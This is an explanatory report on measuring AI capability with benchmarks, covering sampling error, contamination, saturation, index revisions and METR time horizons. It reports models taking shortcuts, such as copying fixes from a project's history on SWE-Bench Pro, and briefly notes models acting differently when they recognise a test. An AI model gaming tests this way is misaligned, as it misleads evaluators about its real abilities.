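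A model's score depends partly on chance, both in which questions are chosen and in how the model answers, since it may reply differently to the same question. Wang found that in comparisons between models, the variation in answers is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so averaging several attempts at each question helps a good deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison of models that score around 50% needs a gap of about 8 points with one attempt each and 2 to 4 points with many. Repeated attempts don't count as extra questions, however. Making the model's replies less random isn't a substitute for repeating them, because it changes how the model behaves, and Miller shows that it can turn variation between attempts into variation between questions, which more attempts can't average out.

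Questions that share a passage can widen the margin of error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error for one set of results was three times what the simple formula gave.

Leaderboards can also show false leads because they compare many models. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false lead, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%, if the comparisons are independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, therefore recommends analysing all the models together, pairing their results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for such calculations, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the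 gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

Asking more questions makes all these margins smaller, but it won't correct a score that is wrong because the model was trained on the questions or the answer key has mistakes.

### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether models can fix software bugs. It has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to fix the bug. It succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests that the model was not shown. The original fixes are public because the projects are, so a model may have trained on them.

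A developer can search its training data for the test items, although a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders, who rarely have access to the data, can try to get the model to recite the items. They can also compare its scores on questions published before and after its training data ends, but the newer questions may be harder.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes doing this for that benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the problem descriptions, the original fixes and the tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answers. All three questioned models reproduced exact details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of its description and fix, including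 line numbers.

Reciting a test item is very good evidence that a model trained on it, but failing to recite it is weak evidence that the model didn't. A recital also doesn't show how many points the model gained from the exposure. A better clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One problem's hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the project's release notes.

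OpenAI concludes that the field needs more privately written tests. Privacy keeps the items off the web, where developers would collect them to train the next model, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on thousands of similar problems. The developer may also see the items when a tester sends them to the developer's servers, or have access to them because it paid for the test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes, and a hidden test can still saturate.

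### Shortcuts and the Winograd Schema Challenge

A shortcut is a way of getting items right without the ability the test is meant to measure. On SWE-Bench Pro, a later test of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified, some models took a shortcut by copying the correct repair from the project's recorded history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its coding index for this reason. With a different test in its place, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Evaluators can easily spot this kind of copying in a record of the model's commands, but not from the score alone.

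Levesque and his colleagues designed the Winograd Schema Challenge to rule out other shortcuts, which leave no such record. The sentences come in pairs, and changing a word or two reverses the answer, as in the pair about Paul's phone call to George. They hoped that counting which words tend to occur together would therefore not help, and that a program would need common sense.

In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models trained further on tens of thousands of similar sentences were getting about 90%. Hardly anyone concluded that machines had acquired common sense, because the items had been public for years and some were easier than intended. In "The knife cut the rope because it was sharp", for example, a program can correctly pick the knife as the meaning of "it" merely by associating "sharp" with "knife".

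Marking the twins together makes the test stricter. A program that ignores the changed word will give the same answer to both and get one right, so it scores 50% on single items and zero on pairs. A program that guesses at random drops from 50% to 25%. Passing the paired version would rule out both guessing and ignoring the changed word, but a program trained on enough similar twins might still have learned patterns specific to this kind of sentence. The 90% was a real improvement at working out what pronouns refer to, but it left open how the models did it and whether they could apply the same knowledge elsewhere.

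A more recent approach makes the shortcut lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with very unusual rules and asked models to write in them without seeing any examples. Following familiar word patterns would often produce the wrong output. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, though familiar patterns still strongly influenced the results. This is good evidence against the explanation that models only reproduce common sequences of words, and it doesn't depend on how they avoid doing so.

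A model may also act differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Changing the questions

If a model solves a problem by reasoning, it should still solve it when the names are changed. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They replaced the names and numbers in 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K with blanks, then had a program fill in each problem 50 ways. They tested more than 20 models, and average scores were 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points lower than on the original questions. GPT-4o's drop, from 95.2% to 94.9%, was too small to be meaningful.

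The models did much worse when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In a problem about how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, the added remark was that five of them were a bit smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five. Such remarks lowered scores by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o, and more than 65 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the largest drop.

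The result was good evidence that those models had not mastered grade-school word problems as well as their GSM8K scores suggested, but it is much less clear whether it showed that they could not reason. Pupils also learn to expect every number in a textbook problem to matter, and the study did not test how many of them would subtract the kiwis. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the model. o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering, lost about half as much as GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 2024 drops shouldn't be quoted as facts about language models in general. Finding out whether a current model has the same weakness requires running altered questions on that model.

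Changing the numbers in a question can make the arithmetic harder, so a drop in score may have nothing to do with memory. A tester can guard against this by giving people both versions or by keeping the numbers about the same size. Jo and Wilson also point out that most benchmarks have only one phrasing of each question. Using several would show how much the score depends on wording, and the tester should then treat all phrasings of a question as one group when calculating the sampling error.

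### When the scoring is wrong

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix a faulty benchmark, the original SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, three engineers per problem, and kept 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

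They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In one problem, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate faults but the description covers only one, so models often repaired the described fault correctly and still failed.

There are about 82 of these faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. But models did solve some of them, apparently by remembering requirements that the description left out. At that level, a higher score could easily mean more exposure to the answers instead of more skill. OpenAI gave this as its reason for no longer reporting the score, and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI competes on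 these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But it published examples that anyone can check, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder, one task's description called for a single space, but its hidden test required two.

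When the share of faulty items is known, it is tempting to correct for it. Epoch AI does this for the first version of FrontierMath, whose error rate was 40% or more, by rescaling scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%:

corrected score = score / (1 − share of faulty items)

Dividing a score by the share of sound items makes sense if models get no credit on faulty ones, as with a wrong number in an answer key. For SWE-Bench Pro it would give 80.3 / 0.70, or about 115%, which is impossible. Models could get credit on its faulty problems because some tests were lenient enough to pass incomplete repairs, and because models could sometimes guess or remember what a description left out. The first audit could not have found many lenient tests, because it examined only problems that a model had failed. Anyone checking the scoring should therefore also look at a random sample of the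 answers marked *correct*.

### Questions to ask about a headline score

- Which version of the model took the test, and with what instructions, tools and computing budget? Did its rivals have the same?
- Does the score count the model's first answer, or any correct answer among many?
- How many items are there, and how many are independent? For scores near 90% on about 200 items, treat a lead of less than four points as a tie unless a question-by-question comparison shows otherwise.
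- If the claim is that the model beats people, who were they, how long did they have, and what were they allowed to use?
- When did the items and answers become public, and has the developer had access to them?
- Has anyone read the records of the runs to see how the model got its answers?
- Does the score hold up on reworded or newly written items?
- Has anyone other than the test's makers checked the scoring, including answers marked correct?

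## Recognising when a test no longer separates models, and replacing it

In the early years of language models, people often compared them by their scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 got 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, so close that the differences could be chance. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which limits scores to about 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their models' results on the test.

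### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest any model could get. If those scores cluster well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated.

A stagnated benchmark may begin to separate models again without any change to its items. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, on which scores stayed low until models began to reason at length. Anyone who discarded ARC-AGI-1 in 2023 would have missed that improvement. MMLU is different because current scores leave a better model hardly any room to show its lead.

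Two models can both score higher than people on a test and still differ clearly from each other, so passing the human score does not make a test saturated. Saturation also depends on which models someone wants to compare. A hospital choosing among small models that run on its own computers may find large differences on a test that no longer separates the biggest models.

### An index of saturation

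Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by setting the gap between the best model and the fifth best against the gap that chance could produce. With s₁ and s₅ for the two scores and n for the number of items, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

and the index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

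Suppose the top five models score 94%, 93%, 92%, 91% and 90% on a test with 400 questions. Only the first and last scores enter the formula:

SE = √( [0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10] / 20 ) ≈ 0.086

R = 0.04 / 0.086 ≈ 0.47

S = exp(−0.22) ≈ 0.80

The index therefore rates this test as highly saturated.

The result depends heavily on using √n. The usual formula for sampling error divides by n, which here is 400 instead of 20. The standard error would then be 0.019, the gap would be 2.1 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant, and the index would drop to about 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. Some correction for related questions is reasonable, but treating 400 questions as 20 is drastic. The order of the benchmarks is more trustworthy than their five labels, which range from "very low" to "very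 high". When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, the order stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label.

The formula also doesn't account for the maximum possible score, so a high index can mean either that models have nearly reached it or that they are stuck below it. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions, has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. FrontierMath Erdős gets about 0.78, which counts as highly saturated, although the best model solved only two of its 68 problems and the rest solved none. Anyone who uses the index should also look at the scores before deciding that a test is saturated.

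### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly because big developers reported them often or researchers cited them widely. They found high or very high saturation in 29, 14 of them very high. Using the usual standard error would have lowered most of these indices, so the finding that nearly half the benchmarks were highly saturated is partly a result of the formula.

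Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age is not statistically significant. The first figure suggests that many tests stop separating the top models within two years of release.

Hiding the test data did not visibly protect benchmarks from saturation, but only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. A better reason not to rely on secrecy alone is that a model that gets better at chemistry will also do better on hidden chemistry questions.

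Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Experts may write questions that last longer, or people may pay for experts only when they already want a very hard test. ARC-AGI was among the tests that still separated models at the time, but GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of its first two versions. Larger tests also had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as a test gets more items.

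Such a study can describe how common saturation is among well-known tests, but it can't establish that a particular design makes a test last. Old and new benchmarks differ in many ways, and 60 benchmarks are too few to separate those differences reliably. The sample may also exclude benchmarks that saturated within months, before they appeared in enough developers' reports to qualify. The makers of a new test could get better evidence about the effect of keeping items secret by publishing a random half of them, hiding the other half, and checking whether scores rise faster on the published ones.

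Saturation can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. If five models all read 99.9% of the dates and totals on a firm's invoices correctly, the firm can buy the cheapest and keep the test to check that later versions have not got worse.

Akhtar and Reuel call the same score on a flawed test the worst case, because people may believe that a question about a capability is settled when it isn't. They also warn against writing fixed lists of tests into regulation, since officials often can't update the lists as fast as the tests become outdated.

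### What success and failure allow a tester to conclude

To decide whether a model is safe to release, an evaluator often has to show that it can't do something. If a model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test, each of which takes an expert about eight hours, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks, under those conditions, is below about 6%. A model with a 6% success rate would fail all 50 less than one time in twenty (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). The evaluator could then reasonably doubt that the model could carry out a month-long attack made up of many such steps.

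If the model solves all 50 tasks, the test is saturated and gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. The evaluator learns that the model can handle eight-hour tasks, but not whether it would fail at 80-hour or 800-hour tasks.

The lower bound on a model's ability is usually more reliable than the upper bound, since a model may fail a test only because of weak elicitation. But safety decisions need an upper bound, and a saturated test can't provide one.

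METR ran into this problem with its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In February 2026 it estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which took people about 30 hours, so it failed too few tasks to show where its ability ended. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The lower end of the interval was still informative, because almost all the doubt was about how much more than five hours the model could manage.

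Public tests of hacking have had similar trouble. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin used extra training and human expertise, so this doesn't show what an ordinary user could get from a model. The company also sells a rival kind of testing. Slater's main complaint is that many of the tests set isolated, staged challenges, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model could move through a real company's network.

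### Are upper bounds running out?

According to an argument from April 2026, fixed tests that can set an upper bound on a model's abilities are running out, and replacements cost more with each generation of models. For instance, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had used tests to rule this out, but Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on them for that to work. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers, who said the model had not reached the threshold.

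Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Two human baselines for each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work, which the argument prices at more than a million dollars. That implies over $300 an hour. At $50 an hour, which Lee gives as METR's minimum, the bill would be $160,000. Neither figure covers the cost of writing the tasks. A million dollars is a lot for a non-profit and very little for a company that spends billions on computing, so for developers the harder part may be finding the people. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. Building a test also takes months, and models may master it before it is ready.

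Money can't buy ideas for a test either. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of frontier models.

The simplest response is to pay for harder tasks. METR obtained some, and its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gives time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Others would use unsolved problems, which need no human baseline, and give each new batch to several models on the same day, before anyone publishes solutions. The objection is that proving theorems, like chess, lets a computer search for a solution within fixed rules. A model that fails at Erdős's problems might still be very good at breaking into computers.

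Another suggestion is to replace fixed tests with uplift studies, which compare people who do a task with a model's help to people who do it without. These studies test much more directly whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but they take months, and by then there may be a newer model. Surveys of experts are quicker, but outsiders have reason to distrust a company's staff when they judge their own product, and independent forecasters may know too little about it. Auditors with access to a company's internal information could avoid both problems if the public trusted them. Anthropic took a step in this direction in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's.

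If the model has the dangerous ability, none of these methods can give a reassuring result. An evaluator who can no longer rule out an ability may need a better test, but should also consider that the model may have that ability.

The April argument is stronger about danger than about ranking. Late in 2026, the best models still failed often and differed clearly on plenty of tests. But a model that gives perfect answers to only a third of questions about long documents may still be able to write a computer virus. Tests that rank models well may therefore not help us estimate a useful upper limit for the abilities that matter for safety.

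### How one index replaced its tests

The company Artificial Analysis runs models on a set of tests and publishes a weighted average of their scores called the Intelligence Index. It revised the set repeatedly during 2026. VentureBeat describes the January version, and the company's announcements cover the rest.

| Version | Removed | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA (professional work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research physics) |
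| 4.1, June | IFBench (following instructions) | Newer versions of Terminal-Bench, τ-Bench and GDPval-AA |
| 4.2, 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase (projects lasting weeks), GDP.pdf (long documents) |
| 4.3, 7 September | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA (office software), Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5.0, October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, revised versions of CritPt, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam |

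Six of the ten tests in the January index had been removed by the end of October, and the other four had been revised. Artificial Analysis (2026) cited saturation when it announced in June that it was dropping IFBench, and gave the same reason for dropping GPQA Diamond in September. Other changes were meant to bring the index closer to paid work or make it harder to game. Tests with hidden questions or answers rose from 20% of the index in June to 60% in October.

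Replacing tests too often prevents readers from comparing this month's score with last month's. Artificial Analysis held back updates during several major model launches for this reason, but by September it judged that models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.

### Comparing scores across a change of tests

In January the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50, though no model had become worse. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August, and its successor, Opus 5.5, led with 58 in October. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that Anthropic's models were declining.

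Changing the tests doesn't lower every model's score equally, so subtracting a constant won't make old and new scores comparable. At the end of May, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on version 4.0 of the index, according to a copy of the table in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). About two weeks later, they scored 56 and 46 on version 4.1. The gap grew from 4 points to 10 because the new version gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out in many steps with tools.

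Version 5 also widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weights model, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, the new version of Humanity's Last Exam, and on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists neither as private, so the gap there is hard to attribute to open-weights models having trained on public test questions and then done worse on private ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model. The size of the overall gap therefore depends a good deal on which tests are in the index, and a buyer should look at the tests closest to the work they need done.

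A new version can also make a lead look larger without adding any evidence for it. Artificial Analysis cut CritPt's second version from 70 problems to 40 by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every one of five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining problems and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solve the 30 easy problems, their scores on the full set are about 84% and 78%. The gap is 11 points on the short version and 6 on the long one, but it is about four problems on both. Dropping problems that every model solves saves money and spreads the scores out, but a tester has to add problems on which the models might differ to learn more about which is better.

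Changing the tests can alter an estimated trend even when it barely affects the ranking of models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to estimate that the price of AI services, adjusted for improvements in quality, was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the estimated yearly fall by 0.49 log points, because the estimate depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

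Anyone who replaces a test should publish the version number with every score and run several models on both the old test and the new one. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models, although it no longer counts the results in its index. Akhtar and colleagues also advise test makers to decide, while designing a test, what would lead them to revise or retire it. Otherwise a company that makes both models and tests could drop a test just when a rival takes the lead.

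Running both tests works only while some models score in the informative range of each. To compare models released years apart, Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index that places them on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does something similar by jointly estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models.

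## Comparing scores from tests of different difficulty

To compare models that took different tests, researchers need to know how much harder one test was than the other. Epoch AI works this out from the scores of models that took several tests. METR times people on each task and treats tasks that take longer as harder.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Both organisations use item response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. Educational testers have relied on it since the 1960s. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives the example of 200 students who take a mathematics exam with 50 questions. Their percentage scores depend partly on which questions the examiner picked. With item response theory, the examiner can use the full table of right and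 wrong answers to work out which questions were hard, and can then compare students who sat different exams, as long as the exams share some questions.

The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

Here C is the test taker's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between C and D. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when C is one unit higher than D, 88% when C is two units higher, and 27% when C is one unit lower. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that chess ratings use the same equation, with an opponent in place of the question.

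The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their natural logarithm (the log-odds) equals C − D. An 88% chance of success gives odds of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3 to 1, and log-odds of about 2.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI applies this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumes that

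expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

Suppose that model A scores 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and model B scores 27%. Their log-odds are

ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 for A

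ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1 for B

A is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and B is one unit below it, so the gap between them is three units. If the slope were 2, the same scores would mean a gap of only 1.5 units, because on a steeper benchmark the same difference in ability makes a larger difference in score.

The scale is useful when two models have no test in common. Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy benchmark, a newer one gets 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and the newest gets 73% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, the old model's ability is 0 and the newer one's is 2. The newer model's 27% puts it one unit below the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. The newest model's 73% puts it one unit above the hard benchmark, at 4, so it is four units ahead of the old model.

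A tester can check this result by giving the newest model the easy test. If the model is four units above that benchmark, it should score σ(4), or 98%. If it scores 90%, the two benchmarks may be measuring different abilities, or the easy one may have a faulty answer key.

Real data have many more gaps. According to Lewis, the ECI covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but a typical model has been tested on only a minority of those benchmarks. Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI also adjusts for benchmarks where guessing earns marks or where errors in the answer key make a score of 100% impossible.

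The ECI's zero and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on Epoch AI's first version and scores 150 on the current one only because the scale changed. An ECI of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one with 75. Readers also need to know how other models scored to interpret the number.

### Using human time as the scale

METR measures time horizons in a familiar unit, the time human professionals take to complete a task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one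 person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5.

When nobody has attempted a task, or too few people have succeeded at it, an expert estimates how long it would take a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026. Estimates are most common for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

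Each model attempts every task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff also check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. The constants a and b describe the model. Each time the task length doubles, log₂(t) rises by 1 and the log-odds fall by b.

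A model with a = 4 and b = 0.5 has a 50% chance of success when the log-odds are zero, which happens at log₂(t) = 4 / 0.5 = 8. Its 50% horizon is therefore 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. For an 80% chance, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Then log₂(t) = (4 − 1.39) / 0.5 ≈ 5.2, so the 80% horizon is about 37 minutes.

| Task length for a person | Log-odds | Model's chance of success |
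|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 37 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | −1 | 27% |

METR's method is a form of item response theory that measures a task's difficulty by how many minutes people take to complete it. METR then only has to estimate the models' abilities from their scores, whereas the ECI has to estimate the benchmarks' difficulty from the scores as well.

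Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for four hours, though readers often take it that way. The model's chance of solving a particular four-hour task may also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

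The best public models' horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew slightly more than threefold a year.

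### How much the figures depend on METR's choices

METR's horizon estimates changed when it revised its test in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made growth look faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. On the revised test, starting the trend in 2024 instead gave 89 days. A quoted doubling time should therefore come with the period it covers and the version of the test.

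In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts were much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original guess but comes from a different set of tasks.

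Improving a model's results can also lower its estimated horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Barry explains in a March note for METR (2026) that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a strong model fails a few of them, fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to a factor of two.

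A handful of tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as the curve does. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry suspects this is mostly the effect of having so few tasks, because nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 does well on elsewhere. The drop also looks like contamination, though Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

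The human times are imprecise too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

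Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect METR's time horizons more than the horizons' growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time from one doubling to the next stays the same.

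An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose horizons appear to rise from ten minutes to ten hours in 20 months. That is 5.9 doublings, one every 3.4 months. If METR's times for short tasks are right but its ten-hour tasks really take five hours, there were only 4.9 doublings, one every 4.1 months. METR may have given its harder tasks to faster people, a possible cause that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. More timings of long tasks would help most here.

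Growth curves that fit past data about equally well can give different forecasts. Moss fitted four curves to METR's January data and found that they matched it about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the first month-long horizon came in September 2028 on average, and with a curve that speeds up, it came in November 2027. With a curve that levels off, the horizon almost never reached a month.

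Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length and pull the success rate down. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its curve already reflects this because it uses the results from all the tasks. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method but kept his estimates. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes and Moss estimated five. A third analysis, by Barry, gave recent leading models about twice METR's figures. An 80% horizon is therefore unreliable, since competent statisticians get such different answers from much the same data.

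### Tenfold jumps are not all alike

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks with

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂(t))

where f can bend in any way the data suggest, as long as difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. All the models share the same f.

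The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Language models found tasks in that range about equally difficult, so a model that solves half the three-minute tasks needs only a slight improvement to solve half the 30-minute tasks. It has to improve much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases in task length, and they look the same size on METR's plot.

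This is good evidence, because Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks left out of the fitting. The new curves predicted success better than the best straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The finding therefore changes the estimated horizons for 2023 and 2024 more than the latest ones. It doesn't refute exponential growth in the horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge that growth.

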